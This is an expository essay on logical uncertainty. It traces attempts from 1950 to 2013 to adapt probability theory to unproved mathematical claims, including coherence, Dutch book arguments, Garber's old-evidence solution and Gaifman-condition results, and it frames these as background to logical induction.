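# Logical induction: replacing the requirements for probabilities over mathematics instead of repairing them

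## Why probability theory cannot describe uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement when what one already accepts determines whether it is true, but one has not had time to work out the answer. For example, the rules of arithmetic determine whether a given hundred-digit number is prime, but a person who knows those rules can still be unsure until someone does the calculation. Mathematicians also hold uncertain opinions about unproved conjectures, as programmers do about what a slow program will output.

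Ordinary probability theory cannot describe uncertainty about whether a provable statement is true, because its rules give every provable statement probability 1. From 1950 onwards, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists tried to fix this, mostly by loosening the rules or adding new ones, and they found that several attractive requirements conflict. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes an approach that looks quite different. It treats a reasoner's changing probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy make unbounded profit from them at bounded risk. Whether this replaces the earlier requirements or only amends them again depends on what those requirements were and where they failed.

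### A coin toss and a digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues use a computer with one input wire and one output wire to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. A person who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which she does not know. Thinking cannot tell her how the coin fell, so she has to look at it and then revise her opinion using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of observations. She can work out the digit without any observation by thinking for longer.

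People handle the second kind of ignorance fairly well. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, which as far as he knows nobody has the resources to compute. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly distributed. He also considers a large number $N$ that might be prime. Before trying any division, a sensible probability that it is prime is $1/\ln N$, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. Someone who then notices that $N$ is odd should roughly double that probability, even though she has learned nothing new about the outside world.

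Uncertainty about mathematics matters in practice mostly for computations that take too long to run. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) gives the example of a reasoner who wants to know which of two programs will finish first on a particular dataset, without running both.

### Sentences, proofs and coherence

Stating the problem precisely requires a formal theory, which has a language with exact grammar, a set of axioms, and rules of inference. A sentence is a formula of the language that makes a complete claim, with no variable left open. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each an axiom or derived from earlier lines by a rule, and a theorem is the last sentence of a proof. A computer can check a proof line by line, so it can also list all the theorems, one after another, by working through every possible proof.

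Peano arithmetic is the standard example. Its axioms concern zero, the operation of adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Its language can also express claims about computer programs, and whenever a program halts with a certain output, one can turn the record of the run into a proof that it does so. Peano arithmetic therefore settles every individual digit of pi. A sentence is refutable if the theory proves its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that, if the theory is consistent, some sentences are undecidable, meaning neither provable nor refutable.

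Now let $P$ give each sentence a number between 0 and 1. In the definition that Garrabrant and colleagues use in *Inductive Coherence*, $P$ is coherent with respect to a theory $T$ if it obeys two rules:

1. If $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $P(\varphi)=1$.
2. If $T$ proves that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are not both true, then $P(\varphi \lor \psi)=P(\varphi)+P(\psi)$.

A sentence and its negation exclude each other, so by the second rule their probabilities add up to the probability of "$\varphi$ or not $\varphi$". That is a theorem, so the total is 1, and $P(\neg\varphi)=1-P(\varphi)$. A refutable sentence therefore gets 0, because its negation is a theorem. If $T$ proves "if $\varphi$ then $\psi$", then $\varphi$ and $\neg\psi$ exclude each other, so $P(\varphi)+P(\neg\psi)$ is the probability of "$\varphi$ or not $\psi$" and cannot exceed 1. Substituting $1-P(\psi)$ for $P(\neg\psi)$ gives $P(\varphi)\le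 P(\psi)$, which means that whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim.

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that such an assignment is a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways of giving every sentence a truth value while keeping the theorems true. Only undecidable sentences can be true in some of these ways and false in others, so only they can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

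### The argument from sure loss

The classic argument for obeying the two rules is about betting. It goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in "Truth and Probability", and to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). Suppose that a reasoner who gives a sentence probability $q$ considers $q$ dollars a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together lose her money however things turn out.

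Breaking either rule exposes her to a sure loss. If she gives a theorem probability 0.9, a bookie can buy the ticket on it from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar. If she gives two mutually exclusive claims 0.3 each but gives "one or the other" 0.5, the bookie can sell her the two single tickets for 60 cents and buy the combined ticket from her for 50. If either claim is true, she collects a dollar on one ticket and pays out a dollar on the combined one, and if neither is true, no ticket pays, so she loses ten cents in every case.

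Conversely, prices that obey the probability axioms are safe from any such finite set of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman with independent proofs of this, both from 1955. De Finetti called prices that no bookie can exploit in this way "coherent".

A familiar objection to the argument is that the reasoner might refuse to bet, or never meet a bookie clever enough to take advantage, so at best the argument concerns exposure to loss. A less obvious difficulty is that "however things turn out" can be read in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three versions of the axiom about certain truths. One covers only the tautologies of propositional logic (sentences that a truth table shows to be true), another covers all logical truths, and the most demanding covers all necessary truths. Each goes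 with a different idea of what makes a loss sure. Under coherence over Peano arithmetic, a loss is sure if it occurs in every case consistent with the axioms, even if nobody has worked this out.

### From coherence to omniscience

Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, "if A then B" holds whenever B is true, even when A has nothing to do with B, so "if 1+1=2, then the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is true. It is also a theorem of Peano arithmetic, because calculating the digit proves its second half. By the inequality above, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1+1=2. She gives 1+1=2 probability 1, so she must also give probability 1 to the digit being a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applied to the negation forces her to give the claim probability 0, so in neither case can she assign the sensible value of 1/10.

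The problem extends beyond pi. A coherent reasoner gives probability 1 to every consequence of the axioms, however long its shortest proof is. This property, knowing every logical consequence of what one accepts, is called logical omniscience. Bayesian updating does not solve the problem. Updating on a newly proved theorem $\theta$ replaces $P(\varphi)$ by $P(\varphi\land\theta)/P(\theta)$, which equals $P(\varphi)$ because $\theta$ already had probability 1. Yuan points out that a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic can change when updated on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which the theory cannot prove about itself (assuming it is consistent). Updating on the result of further calculation leaves the assignment unchanged.

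The betting argument looks much less persuasive here. If a reasoner sells a ticket on the digit for ten cents to a bookie who has already computed that it is a 7, she loses 90 cents. The loss was sure in the theorem's sense, but she only traded with someone who knew more mathematics. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this objection in 1990, and Garrabrant and colleagues repeat it, noting that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if "sure" means "decidable", the argument no longer supports certainty in every logical truth, because no general procedure can determine whether a sentence is a logical truth. It suggests that a confidence of one half seems more reasonable than full confidence for someone who has no idea whether a sentence is a logical truth.

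Coherence can still be defended as an ideal, the state of a reasoner who has thought forever. Garrabrant and colleagues grant in *Inductive Coherence* that a good reasoner's opinions ought to approach this state in the limit, which is a reasonable requirement. But no machine can be in that state at any moment, however fast it runs.

### No algorithm is coherent over Peano arithmetic

$P$ is computable if an algorithm can take any sentence and any desired precision and return a fraction within that precision of the sentence's probability. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no computable $P$ is coherent over it.

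No algorithm can pick out the theorems, but this alone does not rule out computing a coherent $P$, because $P$ may also give probability 1 to undecidable sentences. The first rule alone can be satisfied without any computing, by giving every sentence probability 1. But a coherent $P$ does separate provable sentences from refutable ones, since it gives the former probability 1 and the latter 0. Let $S$ be the procedure that computes a sentence's probability to within 1/4 and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. $S$ always halts, and it answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Its answers to undecidable sentences can be anything.

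No such $S$ exists, because we could use it to write a program $D$ that contradicts it. A standard theorem of computability guarantees that programs can refer to their own code, so $D$ can construct the sentence "$D$ outputs 0" and run $S$ on it. Then $D$ outputs 1 if $S$ answers "yes" and 0 if $S$ answers "no".

Since $S$ always halts, so does $D$, and Peano arithmetic can prove what $D$ outputs. If $S$ answers "yes", then $D$ outputs 1, so the theory refutes "$D$ outputs 0" and $S$ should have answered "no". If $S$ answers "no", then $D$ outputs 0, so the theory proves "$D$ outputs 0" and $S$ should have answered "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so neither $S$ nor the computable coherent $P$ that would have supplied it exists. In logicians' terms, the provable and refutable sentences are computably inseparable.

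The obstacle also matters outside arithmetic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of scientific evidence whose language could express all of empirical science and whose probabilities a "learning machine" could compute. Such a language contains arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) look for the most accessible probabilities that the two rules allow for such a language, and they too conclude that these cannot be computable.

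### Computable approximation

Some algorithms assign probabilities that become coherent in the limit. Mercier and colleagues use an old construction from logic. It lists all the sentences and starts a collection with the theorems of Peano arithmetic. It then goes down the list, adding each sentence unless the collection already refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. The finished collection is consistent and contains each sentence or its negation, so giving its members probability 1 and everything else probability 0 is coherent.

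An algorithm cannot carry this out directly, because it cannot tell that a refutation will never turn up, but it can guess. On its $n$th pass it looks for refutations only among the first $n$ proofs and provisionally accepts every sentence they do not refute. The verdict on the first sentence changes at most once. After that verdict has settled, the second changes at most once more, and so on, so every verdict eventually stops changing. Mercier and colleagues find the resulting probabilities of zero and one unsatisfying, because updating never changes them. They therefore mix several such collections, each built on different assumptions about the empirical facts, to get intermediate probabilities.

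An algorithm of this kind is a computable approximation. It takes a number $n$ and a sentence $\varphi$ and returns an estimate $M_n(\varphi)$, a fraction between 0 and 1. The estimates for each sentence converge to a limit, so $\lim_{n\to\infty}M_n(\varphi)=P(\varphi)$ for every $\varphi$. Abram Demski proposed in 2012 that the field study approximations whose limit is coherent. Such approximations suit the subject because people who think about mathematics also keep revising their opinions and never quite finish.

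We can infer almost nothing about the estimates at finite steps from the fact that their limit is coherent. Mercier and colleagues complain that we never know at a finite step how close the estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low, and they judge this sort of probability useless for finite beings. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims about a program run on the input 7, one that it outputs 0 and the other that it outputs 1. I would call this example decisive if the only aim were useful estimates.

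An approximation with a coherent limit can give both claims probability 1 until it runs the program, and correct the error only then, when the estimate is no longer needed.

So the estimates at finite stages need their own requirements, and it is far from obvious what those should be. Without a solution, researchers usually list desiderata, properties that a good reasoner should intuitively have. Garrabrant and colleagues collect seventeen from the literature. One is that if two claims visibly exclude each other, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone has settled either claim. Another is that, without better information, each possible value of a distant digit of pi should get a probability of about 10%.

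### Repair and reformulation

A set of requirements that nothing satisfies can broadly be either repaired or reformulated. A repair weakens, adds or removes individual requirements, but keeps the same kind of requirement and applies it to the same object. A reformulation changes the object being judged or the form of the requirement.

A small repair is to replace "$T$ proves" with "a truth table shows" in both rules of coherence. An algorithm can satisfy the new rules by treating every sentence that does not break up into simpler ones joined by "and", "or" and "not" as an independent toss of a fair coin, and working out the other probabilities by counting rows of the table. The new rules no longer require omniscience about arithmetic, but they also drop nearly everything else that coherence required. The algorithm gives probability 1/2 to "1+1=2" and to each of the ten claims about the 87,653rd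 digit of pi (written as single quantified sentences), so the probabilities of the ten claims add up to 5, although exactly one claim is true.

When a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on Tuesday, nothing that happens on Tuesday can show that the number was right or wrong. We can instead test her record by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which she announced 70%. This test doesn't require any single forecast to meet a standard.

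It is disputed whether logical induction replaces the requirements for probabilities or repairs them. Garrabrant and colleagues say their criterion can be seen as a "weakening" of the rule against Dutch books, and Yuan describes it in much the same way. This suggests a repair, since the criterion still relies on bets but excludes the cleverest bookies. However, the criterion applies to an endless sequence of probability assignments, and no single day's assignment has to obey either rule of coherence, which suggests a replacement. Computable approximation had already replaced the single assignment with a sequence, but it kept the old requirement and applied it to the limit.

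## 1950 to 1990: weakening the rules for reasoners who have not finished thinking

The earliest repairs still concerned one person's probabilities at one time. They loosened the rules so that someone who had not finished thinking could obey them, usually by letting her ignore an implication until she had recognised or proved it. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this does not settle what probability she should give a claim before anyone finds the proof. She needs a probability only during that period, so a fair test of each repair is whether it settles this question.

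### Amending an axiom

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, set out a theory that starts from a person's own comparisons, such as being more confident that it will rain tomorrow than that the roof will fall on her. She uses the axioms of probability to derive further comparisons, and her beliefs are reasonable as long as no contradiction emerges. One of the axioms gives logically equivalent propositions the same probability. This axiom requires logical omniscience, because all theorems are logically equivalent to one another.

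Good noticed that his theory therefore rules out the natural betting probability of about 1/10 for the claim that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. He suggested a different axiom, under which two propositions must have the same probability if the person has *seen* that they are equivalent. Most of the theory still holds under this axiom, but its requirements depend on what the person has discovered so far. A theorem gets probability 1 once she has proved it, and a hidden contradiction makes her beliefs unreasonable only once she finds it.

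He thought the change would be useful in practice, because applied mathematicians and chess players often save time by assuming something that is only very likely. For example, people commonly assume that the latest term they have calculated in a convergent sequence is close to the limit because the last three are close together.

The amended axiom no longer forbids a probability of 1/10 for the digit, but it does not favor that answer over less sensible ones. Suppose the person has seen that exactly one of the ten possible digits is right, so that her ten probabilities add up to 1. Until she does the calculation, the axiom lets her give each digit 1/10, but it also lets her give 7 a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. One of Good's theorems yields 1/10 if she judges the ten digits equally probable, but she has to supply that judgment herself. This would not have troubled Good,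 who wanted probability theory to work on subjective judgments and doubted that anyone could construct a generally applicable objective theory.

### The cost of thinking

In a 1967 paper on difficulties in the theory of personal probability, the statistician Leonard Savage used a digit of pi to make a related point. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit can comply fully with the theory only by computing it, even if the computation costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. One possible source of trouble is that, unless the computation clearly costs too much, she has to work out how much thinking the bet deserves, and working that out has a cost too.

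The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's question in the same year, in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability". He proposed that a person should be bound only by the implications she has already recognised. This excuses someone who knows one claim, knows that it implies another, and knows the rule of inference that connects them, but does not know the second claim because she has never combined them.

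Hacking weakened the betting argument to match. In his version, a set of bets shows a fault in a person's probabilities only if she would lose in every case that is possible as far as she knows. If she loses to a bookmaker who has secretly computed the digit, that does not show she was irrational, because as far as she knew, the digit could have been anything.

This fits a limited reasoner much better than the original argument did. But the person who gives the 7 a probability of 0.91 also satisfies it. Her ten prices add up to a dollar, and as far as she knows the digit may well be a 7, so no combination of bets at those prices loses in every case she considers possible.

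### Evidence that everyone already had

Until then, one could regard omniscience as a harmless idealisation, unrealistic about mathematics but good enough for empirical science. The philosopher of science Clark Glymour challenged this view in *Theory and Evidence* (1980) with what philosophers now call the problem of old evidence. By 1915 astronomers had known for more than half a century that the perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, was advancing in a way that existing theory did not explain. Einstein argued for his new gravitational equations by showing that they explained this advance.

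On the usual Bayesian account, evidence $e$ confirms a theory $T$ if $P(T\mid e)$, the probability of $T$ given $e$, is greater than $P(T)$. When everyone already knows $e$, both $P(e)$ and $P(e\mid T)$ equal 1, so Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(T\mid e)=\frac{P(T)\,P(e\mid T)}{P(e)}=P(T).$$

The advance of Mercury's perihelion therefore could not have supported Einstein's theory, a conclusion Glymour considered absurd. He also gave the examples of Copernicus, who argued from observations made over millennia, and Newton, who argued from Kepler's laws.

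Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), splits the problem into two questions. The first is why we still call Mercury's motion good evidence when thinking about it no longer changes anyone's confidence. He accepts the answer that it would have raised our confidence if we had not already known it. That answer does not help with the second question, which is how Einstein's own confidence could rise. Garber proposes that it rose because Einstein learned that his equations implied the known motion. A logically omniscient physicist could never learn this, because she would see everything the equations implied as soon as she thought of them.

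If this is right, an account of how people learn from experiment also needs an account of how they learn logic. Garber adds that the standard theory treats logical and empirical ignorance very unequally. He thinks it is no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

He thought the existing repairs were inadequate. Hacking's version of coherence, which is relative to what a person knows, seemed to him to keep too little of the mathematics of probability and to bring the troublesome notion of knowledge into its foundations. He also examined "evolving probability", an approach he found suggested in several of Good's later papers. In this approach, a person who learns that a hypothesis $h$ implies $e$ sets $P(e\mid h)$ to 1 and then adjusts her other probabilities until they are as coherent as she can make them.

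This instruction does not determine what happens to $h$. Suppose she gave $h$ a probability of 0.4 and "$h$ and $e$" a probability of 0.3. She can make $P(e\mid h)$ equal 1 by lowering the probability of $h$ to 0.3, raising that of the conjunction to 0.4, or raising both to 0.5. In Einstein's case the instruction has no effect, because $P(e)$ was already 1 and so $P(e\mid h)$ was too.

### Implication as a sentence of its own

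Garber wanted people to learn logical facts by ordinary conditioning, updating on "$h$ implies $e$" once they find the proof. This can change their opinions only if the sentence had probability below 1 beforehand, which coherence seems to forbid. He responded by reconsidering the possible cases in which a bettor must avoid a sure loss.

Some Bayesians want to build what Garber calls a scientific robot, which holds probabilities over a language rich enough for all of science. For this robot, the possible cases are the logically possible ones. Garber prefers to think of Bayesian theory as a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, such as $h$, $e$ and "$h$ implies $e$", written $h\vdash e$. The calculator treats all three as atoms, with no internal structure, so every way of marking them true or false counts as a possible case.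 Coherence then requires certainty only about what a truth table shows. This is the truth-table repair of the previous section, with a new sort of sentence added to the language.

A sentence without structure could mean anything, so he adds a clause to make $\vdash$ behave like implication:

$$P\big(A\land B\land (A\vdash B)\big)=P\big(A\land (A\vdash B)\big).$$

She gives zero probability to the case in which $A$ is true and $A$ implies $B$ but $B$ is false. He proves that the clause does not bring omniscience back, because some assignment obeys both it and the truth-table rules while giving every sentence of the form $A\vdash B$ a value strictly between 0 and 1, except when $A$ is a tautology and $B$ a contradiction.

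Suppose a physicist is certain of $e$ and gives $h$ and $h\vdash e$ a probability of 0.4 each. The cases in which $e$ is false have probability 0, which leaves four. Garber gives 0.3 to the case in which $h$ and the implication are both true, 0.1 to $h$ without the implication, 0.1 to the implication without $h$, and 0.5 to neither. When she proves the implication, she discards the cases without it. Her confidence in $h$ rises from 0.4 to $0.3/(0.3+0.1)=0.75$, although she has learned nothing new about the planets.

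The rise in her confidence depends on how she spread her probability over the four cases. He observes in a note that the same construction can also lower her confidence or leave it unchanged. The second and third rows of the table below apply his construction to the same starting values.

| Starting probabilities | $h$ and $h\vdash e$ | $h$ only | $h\vdash e$ only | Neither | $h$ before the proof | $h$ after the proof |
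|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garber's example | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| $h$ and the implication independent | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Implication less likely if $h$ is true | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

All three physicists obey every rule, start with the same confidence as each other in $h$, in $e$ and in the implication, and learn the same proof. The proof raises a physicist's confidence in $h$ exactly when she thought the implication more likely if $h$ was true than if it was false. Garber admits that he could not describe in any illuminating way when a physicist ought to think so. He had objected that evolving probability left the effect of a proof undetermined. Conditioning determines the effect, but only from starting probabilities that his rules leave almost entirely free.

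His rules leave the probability of the implication just as unconstrained. He proves that, apart from a few degenerate cases, for any two numbers strictly between 0 and 1, infinitely many permitted assignments give the first to the hypothesis and the second to the implication, and let the proof raise confidence in the hypothesis. He wanted this theorem to show that old evidence can always support a hypothesis. It also shows that his rules allow any probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an implication before its proof.

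### Objections to the new sentence

Garber had put the proposal to Glymour while Glymour's book was still in manuscript. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between evidence and theory is what matters, but he thought the connection itself was the interesting part and the change in degree of belief was at best a by-product. Garber replied that someone still has to say how much a given connection should count. Glymour's own theory of confirmation lets a scientist use auxiliary assumptions, and with a sufficiently contrived assumption, data from a sociological study can support an equation of physics.

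The extra clause places few constraints on implication, which is a more damaging worry for logical uncertainty. Garber points out that the clause would still hold if one read $A\vdash B$ as "$A$ and $B$". It also allows a person to be certain that $A$ implies $B$ and that $B$ implies $C$, while giving "$A$ implies $C$" a probability of 0. Garber could have added clauses to exclude such cases, but he warns that each one takes away some freedom and moves the reasoner closer to omniscience. The reasoner also still has to recognise every tautology, which is a lot to ask of someone who was supposed to have limited time. A truth table for a hundred atomic sentences has about $10^{30}$ rows.

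Philosophers remain divided about whether the approach explains old evidence. Jeffrey built on it in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, published in the same volume. In 1990 Eells considered the general strategy sound. It drops omniscience and counts the discovery of the logical connection as the new evidence. In 2015 Hartmann and Fitelson, and separately Sprenger, published versions in which the hypothesis need only explain the evidence, not strictly imply it. Kinney's *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019) argues that these versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) argues that no solution of this kind can work.

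The outcome of that dispute matters less here because, even if learning an implication is exactly what persuaded Einstein, a physicist who has not yet found the derivation still needs to know how likely it is that one exists.

### Which bookmakers count

Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker Dutch book argument, under which a person would not count as irrational merely for losing to a bookmaker who knows more mathematics. Neither said which bookmakers should still be unable to guarantee her a loss, and that choice greatly affects what she can learn from the argument about unproved claims.

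Suppose she values a ticket that pays $1 if a given digit of pi is a 7 at 90 cents, and does so for each of a thousand distant digits. A bookmaker who has computed none of them, but has noticed that about a tenth of the earlier digits are 7s, sells her all thousand tickets for $900. If the pattern continues, he pays out about $100. By Hacking's version of the argument, she has done nothing wrong, because as far as she knows all thousand digits could be 7s, and then she would make money. Yet her prices were obviously bad, and the bookmaker was able to exploit them without knowing any digit that she didn't.

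Allowing every bookmaker would make the betting argument too strict. A bookmaker who had computed all thousand digits could buy tickets on only the 7s from someone who charged a sensible ten cents each, and the seller would be sure to lose money. A useful version has to include the bookmaker who noticed the pattern and exclude the one who computed every digit. Hacking and Eells did not say how to separate the two. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues did so by admitting only strategies that run in polynomial time.

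## 1964 to 2013: ideal probabilities over all sentences, and the proofs that requirements conflict

Hacking and Garber wanted rules for someone who has not finished thinking. Logicians had meanwhile started with an ideal reasoner who has thought forever and so knows every theorem. Coherence leaves her some freedom only about undecidable sentences, and it doesn't determine whether an algorithm could approach her beliefs step by step. Several natural requirements on how she uses that freedom rule out any such algorithm.

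### Probabilities as mixtures of complete theories

A complete theory contains, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation. In these terms, Gaifman's 1964 result is that every coherent $P$ comes from a probability distribution $\mu$ over the complete consistent theories that include the axioms of Peano arithmetic:

$$P(\varphi)=\mu(\{T : \varphi\in T\}).$$

The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the complete theories that contain it. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove a version of this for higher-order logic, which can also describe functions and functions of functions. They also illustrate the result with a tree. They list all sentences in some order, split a total probability of 1 between the first sentence and its negation, then split each share between the second sentence and its negation, and so on.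 The only restriction is that a branch gets zero probability if the axioms refute the combination of sentences along it.

For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ are undecidable sentences, $A$ implies $B$, and $A$ gets probability 0.6 and $\neg A$ gets 0.4. All of the 0.6 must then go to $B$, because the axioms refute "$A$ and not $B$". If the axioms refute neither "not $A$ and $B$" nor "not $A$ and not $B$", the 0.4 can be split in any proportion. Giving 0.1 of it to $B$ and 0.3 to $\neg B$ makes $P(B)=0.7$. An infinite path with no contradictions is a complete consistent theory, so spreading probability down the tree amounts to spreading it over such theories. Hutter and colleagues point out that this procedure is not an algorithm, because no algorithm can decide in general which branches are contradictory.

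Choosing coherent beliefs therefore means choosing weights for complete theories, and coherence accepts any weights. Further requirements have to narrow the choice.

### Learning that every case holds

One such requirement concerns universal claims. "Every number has property $\varphi$" implies each finite batch of its instances, so a coherent reasoner is at most as confident in the whole claim as in the batch. The Gaifman condition requires the difference to vanish as the batch grows:

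$$P(\forall x\,\varphi(x))=\lim_{n\to\infty}P\big(\varphi(0)\land\varphi(1)\land\dots\land\varphi(n)\big).$$

Gaifman introduced the condition in his 1964 paper, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him two years later.

It matters because of what it does for learning. Suppose the language has an extra predicate $B$ about which the axioms are silent, such as "ball number $x$ from an endless urn is black". After the reasoner has seen that balls 0 to $n$ are black, her probability that all of them are is

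$$P\big(\forall x\,B(x)\mid B(0)\land\dots\land B(n)\big)=\frac{P(\forall x\,B(x))}{P(B(0)\land\dots\land B(n))}.$$

If the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator falls towards 0.1, her confidence approaches 1. If the denominator falls only to 0.3, her confidence never passes one third, however many black balls she sees. Hutter and colleagues prove that she can learn a universal claim in this way exactly when the numerator is above zero and the denominator converges to it.

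The missing 0.2 in the second case is the probability of complete theories that contain "some ball is not black" together with "ball 0 is black", "ball 1 is black", and so on for every number that one can write down. No proof can derive a contradiction from these sentences, because a proof uses only finitely many of them. An interpretation that makes them all true has to contain extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call nonstandard numbers. Hutter and colleagues give an example in which $B$ holds for every ordinary number and fails for a single nonstandard one. A reasoner who assigns probability 1 to this interpretation is certain of every instance and also certain that the generalization is false. Under the Gaifman condition, such theories have probability 0.

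### Leaving room for every possibility

A reasoner also can't learn a claim she has given probability 0, since no evidence can raise that probability. Hutter and colleagues therefore add a condition named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, the nineteenth-century mathematician who held that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, does not happen. In its strong form, every consistent sentence must have positive probability. Gaifman and Marc Snir had called this "non-dogmatic" in 1982.

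The strong form conflicts with the Gaifman condition, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power. An example is the sentence "some proof from the axioms of Peano arithmetic ends in 0=1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no proof does, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for any particular proof by checking it line by line. For every finite set of proofs, the probability that none ends in 0=1 is therefore 1, so the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability 0. But Peano arithmetic can't refute the sentence, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The sentence is therefore consistent with the axioms, and strong non-dogmatism requires its probability to be positive.

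Hutter and colleagues keep the Gaifman condition but weaken the other one, requiring positive probability only for sentences that are true in some "separating" interpretation. Roughly, an interpretation is separating if, whenever two functions the language can describe differ, the language can also name an input on which they differ. In arithmetic, this excludes the sentence that 0=1 has a proof, because only a nonstandard number could encode such a proof.

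A short construction shows that the two conditions are now compatible. It lists the sentences that have a separating interpretation, chooses one such interpretation for each, and gives the $i$th choice the weight $1/(i(i+1))$. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. Each sentence on the list has probability at least the weight of its interpretation. Each interpretation satisfies the Gaifman condition, and so does the weighted mixture. The resulting reasoner can learn every universal claim that has a separating interpretation, and Hutter and colleagues prove that no weaker pair of conditions would allow this.

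They intend these probabilities as a starting point. Given probabilities for a few sentences, they propose moving to the assignment that agrees with them and is closest to the starting point in relative entropy. For instance, if the only requirement is that $A$ have probability 0.9, the new assignment keeps all the old probabilities conditional on $A$ and on $\neg A$, and mixes them in the proportion 9 to 1.

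The first step of the construction requires the list of sentences that have a separating interpretation, which no algorithm can produce. This does not settle whether an algorithm could approach the result in the limit.

### A theory drawn at random

In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski chose weights that an algorithm can approach. He modeled them on algorithmic probability, which assigns more weight to hypotheses that short programs can produce. His method builds a theory from sentences generated by random programs, adding each sentence unless it contradicts the theory so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

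*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a simple version of the sampling. It draws one sentence at a time from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence a positive probability, and discards any sentence that contradicts those already accepted. Suppose a single draw produces $A$ with probability 0.03 and $\neg A$ with probability 0.01, and no other sentence affects whether either is accepted. Whichever comes up first excludes the other, so $A$ enters the theory with probability $0.03/(0.03+0.01)=0.75$. A run that starts from Peano arithmetic almost surely accepts or contradicts every sentence eventually, so it produces a complete consistent theory, and the probabilities are coherent.

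A search for contradictions may never end, so carrying out the process exactly requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out that an algorithm can still approximate the process more and more closely by searching longer. Demski's prior is therefore a computable approximation with a coherent limit.

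In exchange, it violates the Gaifman condition. Any sentence consistent with the axioms might come up on the first draw, so every such sentence has positive probability. This property, strong non-dogmatism, is incompatible with the Gaifman condition, as shown above with the sentence about 0=1. In the limit, Demski's reasoner still gives positive probability to the existence of a proof of 0=1, while giving probability 0 to each particular proof being one.

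That might look like a defect of this particular prior, which a cleverer choice of weights could remove.

### Certainty about every truth of arithmetic

No choice of weights can remove the conflict. In pure arithmetic, exactly one assignment of probabilities satisfies both coherence and the Gaifman condition, as Mercier and colleagues prove, and no algorithm can approach it.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, illustrates the argument. It is a $\Pi_1$ sentence, meaning that it has the form "for every $x$" followed by a statement that a calculation can check for each $x$. If the conjecture is true, Peano arithmetic proves each instance, so every finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition the conjecture also has probability 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic refutes it by calculating a counterexample, so by coherence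 it has probability 0.

The twin prime conjecture is that beyond every number there is a prime $p$ for which $p+2$ is also prime. It has the form "for every $x$ there is a $y$", again followed by something checkable, which logicians call $\Pi_2$. If the conjecture is true, a search will find a pair beyond any given number, so the theory again proves every instance and the conjecture gets probability 1. If it is false, there is some number $n$ beyond which no pair exists. The sentence "no pair exists beyond $n$" is then a true $\Pi_1$ sentence, so by the previous step it has probability 1. It contradicts the conjecture, which therefore has probability 0.

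The same reasoning works for longer alternations of "for every" and "there is", so it covers every sentence of arithmetic. The reasoner gives probability 1 to each true sentence and 0 to each false one, including the undecidable ones. This leaves her nothing to learn about numbers, although the requirement was supposed to help her learn from instances.

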